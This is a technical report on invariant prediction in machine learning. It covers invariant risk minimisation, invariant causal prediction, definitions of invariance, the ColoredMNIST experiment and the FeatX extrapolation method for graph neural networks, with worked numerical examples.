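# Invariant prediction across environments, and when data augmentation can produce it

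## Environments, variant features and the meanings of "invariant"

Invariant prediction is an approach in statistics and machine learning to building models that keep working when the source of their data changes. When a model trained on retinal photographs from three clinics is used at a fourth, where the lighting, cameras and patients differ, any pattern peculiar to the original clinics may fail. One family of methods compares the sources and keeps only the patterns that all of them share. Data augmentation instead adds altered or combined samples to the training set to supply the missing variation. Whether augmentation can achieve the same result as comparing sources depends partly on what "invariant" means, and researchers use the word in several ways.

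Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) illustrate the problem in *Invariant Risk Minimization* with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. A neural network can reach a low error on these photographs by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. If the photographs come from two countries, with 80% of the cows on pasture in one and 90% in the other, then how strongly grass predicts "cow" depends on the country, while the animal's shape predicts it equally well in both. The usual practice of shuffling all the photographs together removes the information needed to detect this difference.

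### The vocabulary

An *environment* is a setting in which someone collects data, such as a country, a hospital, a camera or a year. Each environment e has its own joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. The *risk* of a predictor f in environment e, Rₑ(f), is its average loss there, for instance its average squared error. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) is ordinary training, which pools the data from all the training environments and chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pool.

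Arjovsky and colleagues want something more demanding, a low *worst-case risk*, which is the largest Rₑ(f) over all the environments that could arise, including ones that nobody has sampled. The worst case is meaningful only once someone has decided which changes are plausible. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a set wide enough to include environments with arbitrary labels makes the goal impossible, while a very narrow set can leave out the shift that matters in deployment.

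An *invariant feature* relates to the label in the same way in every environment considered. A *variant feature* changes with the environment, either in its distribution or in its relation to the label, but a feature that predicts the label identically everywhere counts as invariant even if its own distribution changes, as in the example below. In the cow photographs, shape is the invariant feature and background is the variant one. Many papers call a variant feature "spurious" if it predicts the label in training. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, avoid the word because the label may itself cause such a feature, in which case the correlation is not spurious.

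Two more terms describe which values a variant feature takes. The *support* of a distribution is the set of values it can produce. The *span* of some vectors is the set of all their weighted sums, with any real weights, including negative ones. Suppose two numbers describe a background, greenness and brightness, and the training photographs contain only dark pasture, (1, 0), and bright pasture, (1, 1). The support is those two points. The span is the whole plane, so it includes bright sand with no green in it, (0, 1), which equals bright pasture minus dark pasture. Averages of the two training backgrounds are always fully green. Augmentation by extrapolation is conceivable only because an unseen background can lie well outside the support and still be inside the span.

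### A worked example with two environments

Arjovsky and colleagues make the cow problem exact with three variables:

- X₁ ← Gaussian noise with variance σ²
- Y ← X₁ + Gaussian noise with variance σ²
- X₂ ← Y + Gaussian noise with variance 1

Each line is a *structural equation*, which computes one variable from its direct causes and some independent noise. X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, so setting X₁ by hand changes Y, but setting X₂ by hand does not. An *intervention* replaces one or more of these equations, leaves the others unchanged, and so creates a new environment. The training data come from two environments, with σ² = 10 in one and σ² = 20 in the other, and the task is to predict Y by least squares.

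If only X₁ is known, the best estimate of Y is X₁ itself, with error variance σ². X₂ is a second estimate of Y, with error variance 1. The best combination weights the two estimates in inverse proportion to their error variances, which gives a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂.

| Inputs used | Weights, σ² = 10 | Weights, σ² = 20 | Mean squared error in the two environments |
|---|---|---|---|
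| X₁ and X₂ | 1/11 on X₁, 10/11 on X₂ | 1/21 on X₁, 20/21 on X₂ | 0.91 and 0.95 |
| X₂ alone | 20/21 | 40/41 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |

Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same weight in both environments. A rule that ignores both inputs and always predicts zero is also stable, but close to useless. Ordinary training still uses X₂ because, as the right-hand column shows, dropping it multiplies the squared error by eleven in one training environment and by twenty-one in the other. Every variance and covariance in the example is linear in σ², so a pool with equal shares from the two environments behaves like a single environment with σ² = 15, and ERM on that pool puts a weight of 1/16 on X₁ and 15/16 on X₂.

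In a new environment with σ² = 0.1, the pooled rule has a mean squared error of about 0.88, compared with 0.1 for the rule that uses only X₁. If an intervention sets X₂ to one million, the pooled rule predicts about 937,500 regardless of Y. Because X₂ can be arbitrarily large, any linear rule that gives X₂ nonzero weight has infinite worst-case risk.

X₁ remains a reliable predictor across environments because it is the cause of Y. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) built a statistical method on the fact that the distribution of a target, given all its direct causes, stays the same under interventions on anything except the target itself. Arjovsky and colleagues also allow the noise in Y to grow or shrink within a finite range, as long as the expected value of Y given its causes stays the same. However, the rule that uses X₂ is much more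 accurate if the way X₂ is generated never changes and the noise in Y stays near its training level.

### Three meanings of "invariant"

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, list five families of methods for learning "invariant" representations and observe that the methods' notions of invariance often contradict one another. Three meanings matter most in the dispute over whether to compare environments or augment data.

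(a) Arjovsky and colleagues use "invariant" to mean a *stable expectation*. A representation is whatever the model computes from the input before its final classifier. It is invariant in their sense if the expected label, given the value of the representation, is the same in all environments, at every value that the environments share. X₁ passes this test because the expected Y given X₁ is X₁ whether σ² is 10 or 20. Peters and colleagues require the entire distribution of the label to match, and X₁ fails that stricter test because the variance of Y around X₁ is twice as large in one environment as in the other. Under both definitions, invariance is relative to a particular set of environments. If both countries had supplied the same mix of animals and backgrounds, the background alone would also have passed.

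(b) In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define *counterfactual invariance* to mean that the prediction does not change when the variant feature changes and all else stays fixed. If a model predicts the star rating of a film review, replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" should not change its output. Formally, f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′, where X(z) is the input that would have arisen had the variant feature Z taken the value z. The condition concerns individual inputs, so it makes sense even with a single environment. It cannot be checked directly in ordinary data, because each review is observed under only one value of Z.

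(c) The remaining meaning is *statistical independence*: knowing the variant feature gives no information about the prediction. Its advantage is that it can be estimated from an ordinary dataset if the variant feature has been recorded. A small count shows how it differs from counterfactual invariance, which can sound like the same condition.

A dataset has 100 photographs, 50 of cows and 50 of camels. Forty of the cows stand on grass and ten on sand, while forty of the camels stand on sand and ten on grass. A predictor that uses only the animal's shape classifies all 100 correctly. Its output would not change if the background of any photograph were repainted, so it is counterfactually invariant to the background. But it outputs "cow" for 40 of the 50 grass photographs (80%) and 10 of the 50 sand ones (20%). Its prediction depends statistically on the background because shape and background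 are correlated in these data.

Requiring independence here substantially reduces accuracy. A predictor that outputs "cow" equally often on grass and on sand can be right on at most 70 of the 100 photographs, and to reach 70 it has to treat the same animal differently on different backgrounds, which counterfactual invariance forbids. If it may use only shape, independence forces it to output "cow" at the same rate for cows and camels, and its expected score drops to 50. In Example 1, too, predicting from X₁ alone ignores X₂ completely, but the predictions are not independent of X₂ because X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of about 0.69 in one environment and 0.70 in the other.

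In both cases, a weaker form of independence holds among samples with the same label. For example, the shape predictor outputs "cow" for every cow, whatever the background. Veitch and colleagues proved that the form of independence implied by counterfactual invariance depends on the causal direction. When the label causes the input, the prediction must be independent of the variant factor given the label. When the input causes the label and an unobserved common cause links the label to the variant factor, the prediction must be independent of that factor without conditioning on the label. Their proof assumes that the part of the input unaffected by the variant factor is also uncorrelated with it, which they name as the work's main limitation.

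The distinction matters in practice. In their experiments on Amazon product reviews, where the product category influenced the text, penalizing unconditional dependence made the classifier more sensitive to swaps between positive and negative adjectives, while penalizing dependence given the label, which matched the causal direction, made it less sensitive.

Independence can also hold while counterfactual invariance fails completely. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example with two fair coins. One coin is the variant feature, and the output is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match. The output is 1 half the time whichever way the variant coin falls, so the two are independent, yet turning the variant coin over always changes the output. The paper also proves that, for a predictor with two possible outputs, no set of independence conditions bounds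 how often changing the variant feature would change the prediction. Enforcing independence may well push a model toward counterfactual invariance, as it did with the product reviews, but independence alone is not evidence that the model is counterfactually invariant.

Counterfactual invariance does not guarantee a stable expectation either. Wang and Veitch discuss screening for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the blood vessels in the retina, using photographs from different clinics. Suppose that a visible sign appears in 90% of diseased retinas and 10% of healthy ones everywhere, and that neither lighting nor camera affects it. In a clinic where half the patients have the disease, a patient with the sign has a 0.9 probability of having the disease. In a clinic where one patient in ten has it, that probability is 0.5. A predictor that uses only the sign is insensitive to lighting, but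 no single probability for the sign is right in both clinics. Wang and Veitch conclude that when the label causes the input, a predictor that is optimal in every environment usually does not exist unless the training procedure first equalises how common each label is.

The rest of this report is about how a learner with data from a few environments can find a predictor that keeps working in the others. One approach is to compare the environments, as invariant risk minimisation does when it seeks a representation on which a single classifier is optimal in all of them. A rival approach is to generate the missing environments. Li, Gui and colleagues (2023) do this in *Graph Structure Extrapolation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* with FeatX, a method that pushes variant features beyond their observed range. Sceptics hold that neither approach is enough without outside knowledge of what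 can change. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) supports their doubts about comparison, showing that the practical form of invariant risk minimisation can miss natural invariances even on very simple problems.

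## The case for comparing environments: invariant risk minimisation

A target's relation to its direct causes stays the same under interventions elsewhere in the system. A learner can therefore gather data from several environments, look for relationships that do not change, and treat them as candidate causal relationships. Peters and colleagues' method, *invariant causal prediction*, does this for measured variables. Arjovsky and colleagues later adapted the idea to neural networks, whose inputs are often pixels rather than a short list of measured variables.

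### Testing subsets of variables

Invariant causal prediction assumes that some unknown subset S\* of the measured variables satisfies

Yᵉ = Xᵉγ\* + εᵉ

in every environment e. The weights γ\* are nonzero only for the variables in S\*, the noise εᵉ is independent of those variables, and both the weights and the noise distribution are the same everywhere. The distribution of the inputs can change in any way. In its faster version, the procedure runs as follows:

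1. For every subset S of the variables, regress Y on S using the pooled data and compute the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values.
2. Test whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment, and reject S if they do not.
3. Report only the variables that appear in every subset that passed.

A variant of the earlier three-variable example shows why the last step is an intersection. X₁ still causes Y and Y still causes X₂, but now the noise in Y and in X₂ has variance 1 in both environments, and only the variance of X₁ changes, from 1 to 4. Separate regressions in the two environments give these results:

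| Subset | Regression weights | Residual variances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 and 5 | Rejected |
| X₁ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | Passes |
| X₂ | 2/3 and 5/6 | 2/3 and 5/6 | Rejected |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1/2 on each, in both environments | 1/2 and 1/2 | Passes |

The pair X₁ and X₂ passes because nothing changed the equation for X₂. Together they also predict Y better than X₁ alone. The intersection still drops X₂, which is correct if the aim is to find causes.

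If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then S\* passes with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever S\* passes, the intersection cannot contain anything outside it. The method therefore returns a false cause with probability at most α, whatever the environments are. However, it may return no causes at all. With a single environment, the empty subset passes, so the intersection is always empty.

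Peters and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data, the intersection contains all the direct causes in certain linear Gaussian models. One way to guarantee this is to intervene separately on each variable other than Y, fixing it at a value different from its usual mean. In some causal graphs, a single intervention is enough if it is on the direct cause downstream of all the others. The example above is such a case, since X₁ is the only cause.

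They tested the method on yeast, using activity measurements for 6,170 genes in 160 unmodified samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The method made eight causal predictions that the deletion experiments could check, and six were correct. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time, and no rival method got more than two of its top eight predictions right. Eight is a small sample, and the result depended on a strict requirement for how well the model fitted. With a looser requirement, 9 of 21 predictions were correct.

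Three features of the method make it hard to use in machine learning. The number of subsets to test doubles with each added variable, so for the yeast data the team first narrowed the candidates to ten genes per target and considered subsets of at most three. The method also needs variables that could plausibly be causes, which single pixels are not. It also requires the noise in Y to stay the same across environments. In the original example, where that noise changes, the method rejects every subset, including X₁.

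### The two-level objective

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) replaces the search over subsets with a search over representations. Let Φ be the function that computes the representation from the input, and let w be the classifier that turns the representation into a prediction (the authors use the word for regression too). Arjovsky and colleagues pose this problem:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

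subject to: w minimises Rₑ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e.

The first line favours accuracy, and the second requires a representation on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment, so retraining that classifier on one country's photographs alone would not improve it for that country. With squared error or cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, this amounts to the stable expectation defined earlier, so the noise in Y can still vary between environments.

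The problem has two levels because checking the constraint means solving another minimisation for each environment every time Φ changes. That is impractical for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty, in four steps.

### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

The first step adds a term λ·D(w, Φ, e) to each environment's risk, where D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e and λ is the weight on D. The rest of the derivation is about choosing D.

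An obvious choice is the squared distance between w and the best classifier for that environment. For least squares, the best classifier has a formula:

wₑ = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦY],

where the averages are over environment e. This choice fails even on the three-variable example. Suppose the representation is (X₁, cX₂), so that c controls how much of X₂ gets through, and suppose w = (1, 0), which uses only the first component. The ideal value of c is zero. When c is small but not zero, the best classifier compensates by putting a huge weight on the second component, and the squared distance works out as

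(σ²/(σ² + 1))² · (1 + 1/c²).

This grows without limit as c approaches zero, then drops to zero at exactly c = 0. Away from that point it falls as c increases, so an optimiser that follows the slope moves away from the solution.

The trouble comes from the matrix inverse. The best classifier also satisfies the *normal equations*, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], which contain no inverse, so the second step is to penalise the amount by which w violates them:

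D = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖².

In the same example this equals c²σ⁴, which is 100c² in one environment and 400c² in the other. Both curves are smooth and lowest at c = 0.

Multiplying Φ by a small number and dividing w by the same number still shrinks the penalty towards zero without changing any prediction. The third step prevents this by fixing w in advance and training only Φ. Fixing w does not limit which predictors the model can represent, because any invertible change to w can be absorbed into Φ.

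The fourth step makes the fixed classifier as simple as possible, namely the number 1. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a predictor with weight vector v can be split into a representation and a simultaneously optimal classifier if and only if v·∇Rₑ(v) = 0 in every environment. In words, making all the predictions slightly larger or slightly smaller must not reduce the error in any environment. A single number is enough to check that. The result is the practical algorithm, IRMv1:

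minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ·‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² ] over Φ.

Φ is now the whole network, and the gradient measures how fast the error in environment e would change if the network's output were rescaled. The penalty works with any smooth loss, including cross-entropy. In training, the published code splits each batch in two and multiplies the gradients from the two halves, because squaring one noisy gradient would overestimate the penalty.

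### The penalty applied to two environments

The original example, with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, is small enough to solve by hand. For a linear predictor aX₁ + bX₂, the gradient in the penalty is

2[σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b²].

With one environment, the pairs (a, b) that make this expression zero form an ellipse that includes the ordinary regression for that environment, so one environment cannot rule out X₂. With two environments, the expression must be zero at both values of σ². It is linear in σ², so b² and the bracketed polynomial must both be zero, which leaves b = 0 and a equal to 0 or 1. The solution with a = 0 always predicts zero and has a total squared error of 60 over the two environments. The solution with a = 1 predicts Y from X₁ alone and has a total of 30, so the accuracy term selects it.

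The pooled ERM rule, with weights 1/16 and 15/16, has a gradient of about +0.59 in the first environment and −0.59 in the second. Slightly smaller predictions would therefore reduce the loss in the first, and slightly larger ones would reduce it in the second. Ordinary training stops at this rule because the two gradients add to zero. The IRMv1 penalty squares the gradients before adding them, so they cannot cancel.

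However, the penalty is weak near the right answer. For small b, the lowest penalty over all a is about 0.8b⁴, while the training error falls roughly in proportion to b. Every finite λ therefore leaves some weight on X₂. The sample code from Arjovsky and colleagues weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error, and the best rule for these two environments at that setting still gives X₂ a weight of about 0.055. They claim only that the penalised solutions approach the exact ones as λ goes to infinity. The penalised objective can also have several local minima, so the result may depend on where training starts.

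### When invariance in training carries over

Finding a rule that is invariant in the training environments is useful only if it stays invariant in new ones. Theorem 9 of the IRM paper gives conditions under which it does. The data follow

Yᵉ = Z₁ᵉ·γ + εᵉ and Xᵉ = S(Z₁ᵉ, Z₂ᵉ).

Here Z₁ holds the invariant features and Z₂ the variant ones. The learner observes only X, a list of d numbers in which the matrix S has mixed the two together. The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁, but Z₂ may be correlated with both Z₁ and ε in any way, and differently in each environment. Some linear map must recover Z₁ from X.

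The representation Φ is a matrix of *rank* r, meaning that it keeps r independent combinations of the inputs. The training environments must lie in *linear general position* of degree r, which has two parts:

- the number of training environments is more than d − r + d/r;
- for every nonzero vector x, the vectors E[XᵉXᵉᵀ]x − E[Xᵉεᵉ], one for each environment, span more than d − r dimensions.

The second part requires the environments to differ in enough independent ways. By the theorem, Φ and w then satisfy the normal equations in all training environments if and only if the resulting predictor is invariant in every environment that fits the model.

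The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the learned rule differs from the invariant one by a nonzero x. Substituting x into the normal equations shows that Φ sends all the vectors in the second condition to zero. A matrix of rank r can send only a space of d − r dimensions to zero, but these vectors span more than d − r dimensions, so the two rules must be the same.

For ten inputs, the theorem requires more than 19 environments at rank 1 and more than 7 at rank 5. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, it requires more than 1,567 at rank 1. A higher rank lowers the number, but the user cannot freely choose the rank, because Φ has to discard every direction that carries a changing correlation with the noise. Arjovsky and colleagues call the result pessimistic, since two environments are often enough in practice. Two are also enough in the three-variable example, where d = 2 and r = 1, although the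 theorem requires more than three.

A companion result, Theorem 10, states that with enough environments, the second condition holds with probability one if the environments' covariance matrices are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. But real environments are not drawn this way. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so they count as one environment, and two similar hospitals may have nearly the same distribution. The theorem also concerns exact averages, so it does not establish how much data a learner needs to tell similar environments apart.

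Unlike the guarantees for invariant causal prediction, Theorem 9 does not require Gaussian data, a causal graph or particular kinds of intervention, and it allows mixed inputs. It still requires everything to be linear. "Invariant Risk Minimization" reports an attempt to extend the theorem to nonlinear representations, but the attempt did not yield a version of general position that could be proved to hold almost everywhere.

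Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, removed the linear restriction from a different part of the theory. They give each environment its own classifier, predict with the average of these classifiers, and adjust each one in turn to lower the average's error in its environment. The process settles at a Nash equilibrium, where no single adjustment helps. If the family of classifiers is closed under addition and rescaling, changing one environment's classifier can turn the average into any classifier in the family, so at an equilibrium the average must already be optimal for every environment. The equilibria are therefore exactly the invariant predictors, even for nonlinear classifiers. This shows how to find predictors that are invariant across the training environments, but the guarantee for new environments is still the one for the linear case.

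### Interpolation and extrapolation

Robust training also uses environment labels, but it minimises the largest error over the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, its solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training errors. In the three-variable example, any such average behaves like a single environment with σ² between 10 and 20, so robust training gives X₂ a weight between 10/11 and 20/21. They argue that robust training therefore only interpolates between the training environments, while "learning invariances with IRM buys extrapolation powers".

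The claim is right about X₂ but overstated about noise. The paper says that robust training works well for noise levels within the training range, and that IRM works well for all noise levels. Yet the pooled rule, which is one of these weighted averages, has a squared error of (σ² + 225)/256, while the invariant rule's error is σ². The invariant rule is better only when σ² is below about 0.88. At σ² = 1,000, far outside the training range, the pooled rule's error is about 4.8 and the invariant rule's is 1,000. The invariant rule's real benefit is protection against changes in how X₂ arises.

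In simulations with ten causes and ten effects of Y, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction in all eight variants, including those with hidden common causes and mixed inputs. Invariant causal prediction tended to reject most variables, including true causes.

### ColoredMNIST

The best-known demonstration of IRM is ColoredMNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They built it in four steps:

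1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Copy the final label to get the colour, then flip the colour with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Print the digit in red if the colour value is 1, and in green if it is 0.

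The digit's shape therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Colour does so 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. To minimise training error, a model should follow colour whenever the two disagree. But a red digit has label 1 with probability roughly 0.8 in the first training environment and 0.9 in the second, so no classifier that relies on colour gives the best probabilities in both.

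These were the original accuracies, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

IRM lowered training accuracy by about 17 points and raised test accuracy by about 50. Its test accuracy came within about six points of that of a network given no colour information, although nobody had specified that colour was the problem when training with IRM.

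The test is favourable to IRM. Colour is a single feature, its reliability differs clearly between the training environments, and the test environment almost completely reverses its relationship with the label. The authors also point out that the mix of digits and the frequency of each label are the same in every environment, so a simpler method that matches the distribution of the network's output among images with the same label could in principle do equally well. That method would fail if the mix of digits changed, but ColoredMNIST does not test this. The trained network was also not fully invariant. At extreme output values, the probability of each label still differed between environments, which the authors attribute to having few images there.

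### Newer versions of the argument

Recent statistical work returns to the problem of choosing variables and tries to make better use of the data than an intersection does. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, assign a probability to each subset of variables. They fit one model of Y given the subset to the pooled data and another to each environment, and then compare how well the two kinds of model explain every data point:

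p(subset | data) ∝ p(subset) × ∏ g(y | x) / pₑ(y | x),

where g is the pooled model, pₑ is the model for environment e, and x contains only the variables in the subset. If the subset is invariant, the two models agree and the ratio stays near 1. If it is not, the pooled model fits worse and the product shrinks with every data point.

They proved that, when exactly one subset is invariant, its probability tends to 1 as data and environments accumulate. The remaining probability shrinks exponentially, and faster when the environments differ more. The assumption of a single invariant subset is important because the probability would otherwise spread over several subsets, as it would over {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} in the earlier table. In one of their simulations, two environments left several plausible subsets and a third environment left only one. A faster approximate version handled all 6,169 genes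 in a yeast dataset without narrowing them down first, and it predicted gene effects more accurately than the older methods.

Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, object that methods of this kind treat the differences between environments as a nuisance to remove. In their model, each variable either helps to produce Y, with one weight shared by all environments, or depends on Y, with a separate weight in each environment. They assign each variable the role that better fits the data. Their definition also excludes a stable effect of Y, such as X₂ in the table, which an ordinary test of invariance accepts. However, to guarantee that the data can identify the right set, they require the strength of such an effect, relative to its noise, to differ between at least two environments. The two environments in the table would not meet that condition.

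The strongest of the new identification results concerns nonlinear systems. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, prove that a base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough to recover an entire causal graph, however many variables it has. Suppose that X₁ causes X₂ through an unknown function of X₁ and a noise term s₂. Take the logarithm of the data's probability density in the base environment, subtract its counterpart in an auxiliary environment, and measure how the difference changes with X₂. Because the causal function is the same in both environments, most of it cancels, which leaves

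(∂s₂/∂x₂) × (a quantity that depends only on s₂).

The first factor is still unknown, but it is the same for both auxiliary environments. The method needs two of them so that dividing one result by the other removes this factor. The remaining ratio depends only on s₂, so it is independent of the cause X₁. The same calculation for X₁ gives a ratio that generally depends on X₂, and this asymmetry reveals the direction of causation.

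The proof assumes that the map from noise terms to observed variables is smooth and invertible, and that there are no hidden common causes. It also assumes that the noise in every variable changes between environments, including the noise in the target variable. Invariant causal prediction requires the target's noise to stay fixed, so the two methods suit different data. Montagna and Locatello argue that knowing the graph allows reliable prediction under new interventions. But their theorem applies only when the causal variables are observed directly, so it does not provide the nonlinear guarantee for raw inputs, such as pixels, that IRM lacks. Their experiments use synthetic data.

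David Lopez-Paz, a co-author of IRM, has since made a philosophical case for the idea in *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026). He argues that a statement's probability under one body of data is a poor guide to whether it is true. If a training corpus repeats often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, a language model trained on it will assign the statement a high probability. A person would check whether newspapers, teachers and encyclopaedias agree. Lopez-Paz takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick the view that an objective fact is one that stays the same under all "admissible transformations", and he treats environments as examples of such transformations.

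Lopez-Paz concedes that the evidence for IRM over ordinary training was limited. He blames the difficulty of the two-level problem and the small amount of information in a label, which reveals little about how a model reached its answer. Language models produce long answers that may show their reasoning, so he proposes looking for invariance there by putting the same question in several contexts, such as the viewpoints of three medical specialists, keeping what the answers have in common, and abstaining if they share nothing. He sketches this procedure without testing it, and notes that contexts generated by one model cannot expose an error that runs through its whole training corpus.

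The argument also depends on which transformations are admissible, and neither Nozick nor Lopez-Paz offers a rule for deciding that in advance. Nozick says that scientists revise their lists of facts and transformations together as they learn more. A learner with two fixed datasets cannot do this, so whoever collected the data has already chosen the transformations.

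## The case for generated samples: a theorem on spanning the variant features

Li and colleagues designed FeatX to generate the missing environments for graph data. They first circulated the work in 2023 as *Graph Structure and Feature Extrapolation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. They argue that if generated samples cover every value of a variant feature while the label stays the same, a well-trained network will predict that label whatever the feature's value. Their theorem requires data from only two environments, however many variant features there are.

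### Graphs whose features take new values

A *graph* is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. A graph's data consist of a table X of node features (such as the type of each atom), an adjacency matrix A that records which nodes share an edge, and a table E of edge features. In some tasks, each graph has one label, such as whether a molecule inhibits HIV. In others, every node has a label, such as the subject of each paper in a citation network.

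A *graph neural network* (GNN) represents each node by a vector, its *embedding*. The vector starts as the node's features, and the network repeatedly updates it by combining it with the vectors of the node's neighbours. After two updates, an embedding can reflect nodes two edges away. For a graph-level task, the network pools the node embeddings into a single vector.

*GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a collection of test problems for graph learning, includes a simple example of features that change between environments. It uses MNIST digits converted into graphs, each given one of seven colours. Digits in five of the colours form the training set, digits in the sixth are used to choose between models, and digits in the seventh form the test set. Colour has no link to the label here, but the test colour is new, whereas in ColoredMNIST both colours appear in training and only their link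 to the label changes. The new colour alone lowers the accuracy of ordinary training from about 78% on the five familiar colours to about 29% on the seventh. *GOOD* also includes a network of players on the streaming site Twitch, where each language is an environment, and a network of university web pages, where each university is one.

Li and colleagues decide which changes to prepare for by assuming that the differences among the training environments are a milder version of the change at test time. If colour differs between training environments, for example, it may differ again at test time.

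### From unseen values to seen ones

Suppose two samples have inputs x₁ and x₂ and labels y₁ and y₂. Any point on the line through them has the form

x₃ = x₁ + a(x₂ − x₁), y₃ = y₁ + a(y₂ − y₁).

Values of a between 0 and 1 interpolate, and values below 0 or above 1 extrapolate. If two photographs have brightness 2 and 3, interpolation gives only values between 2 and 3, whereas a = 2 gives 4 and a = −1 gives 1. Li and colleagues point out that most augmentation methods interpolate, which learning methods already do. They expect such methods to help little when the test data lie outside the training range.

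When the two labels are equal, y₃ is that same label for every a, so one pair of samples can produce any number of new ones without further labelling. The label is sure to stay correct only if the features being changed do not determine it. Exaggerating the difference in colour between two handwritten 3s still gives a 3, but exaggerating the difference between their strokes may not.

### The FeatX algorithm

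FeatX applies this kind of extrapolation to the variant features alone:

1. Build a mask M with a 1 for each feature that counts as variant and a 0 for every other feature. FeatX learns the mask from how much each feature varies among samples that share a label or an environment.
2. Choose two samples with the same label from different environments.
3. Draw two random numbers, λ and λ′, and compute (1 + λ)x₁ − λ′x₂ for the masked features.
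4. Wrap each result into the known range of its feature.
5. Copy everything else from the first sample: its other features, its graph and its label.

In symbols, with M̄ marking the features that stay unchanged,

X_new = M × [((1 + λ)X₁ − λ′x₂) mod D] + M̄ × X₁,

where D holds the range of each feature. The random numbers have no connection with the penalty weight λ in IRMv1. If the samples are whole graphs, x₂ is the feature vector of one random node in the second graph, and the formula combines it with every node in the first.

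The wrapping step adds or subtracts the length of the range until the value falls inside it. For a brightness scale from 0 to 10, a computed value of 14 becomes 4, and −3 becomes 7. Without this step, extrapolation would soon produce values that no real sample could have. But a wrapped value is not always new. If x₁ = 7, x₂ = 3 and λ = λ′ = 1.5, the formula gives 13, which wraps to 3, the brightness of the second sample. The user must also know the range of each feature in advance.

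In the theory, λ and λ′ are separate draws from a normal distribution. In the experiments, Li and colleagues set λ′ equal to λ and drew λ from a gamma distribution, which gives only positive values, because training then converged faster and the results were good. The new point is then x₁ + λ(x₁ − x₂), which lies beyond x₁ on the side away from x₂. The gamma distributions they tried have means between 1 and 18, so the average step from x₁ is 1 to 18 times the difference between the two samples.

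During training, the new features replace the original ones, and the generated samples count as a new environment. The network and the mask learn together by minimising the ordinary classification loss. FeatX uses environment labels to choose pairs and to learn the mask, but its loss contains no penalty that compares environments. FeatX adds little computation beyond the GNN's own.

### The theorem

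Let j be the number of variant features that the mask selects, and let n be the number of samples that FeatX generates. Theorem 4.2, which Li and colleagues state for node-level tasks, has two conditions:

1. The training data contain j samples, from at least two environments, whose variant parts span ℝʲ, the space of all lists of j real numbers.
2. On any given graph, the GNN encoder maps different feature tables X to different embeddings.

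The conclusion is that the prediction of the well-trained network becomes statistically independent of the selected variant features as n → ∞.

Condition 1 holds when none of the j variant parts is a weighted sum of the others. If colour consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, three training colours are enough as long as none is a weighted sum of the other two. Grey samples alone would never be enough, because every grey is a multiple of (1, 1, 1). FeatX could produce new greys from them, but it could produce red only through the wrapping step, which the theorem does not rely on.

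Condition 2 concerns how much the network can distinguish. If two inputs with different labels had the same embedding, no classifier on top of the encoder could label both correctly. GNNs can lose information when they combine a node's neighbours. Suppose one node has neighbours with feature values 1 and 3, and another has neighbours with values 2 and 2. Both neighbourhoods have a sum of 4 and a mean of 2, so a network that relies on either the sum or the mean cannot distinguish them. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) showed that a maximally powerful GNN must never give two different neighbourhoods the same representation, assuming the possible features are countable.

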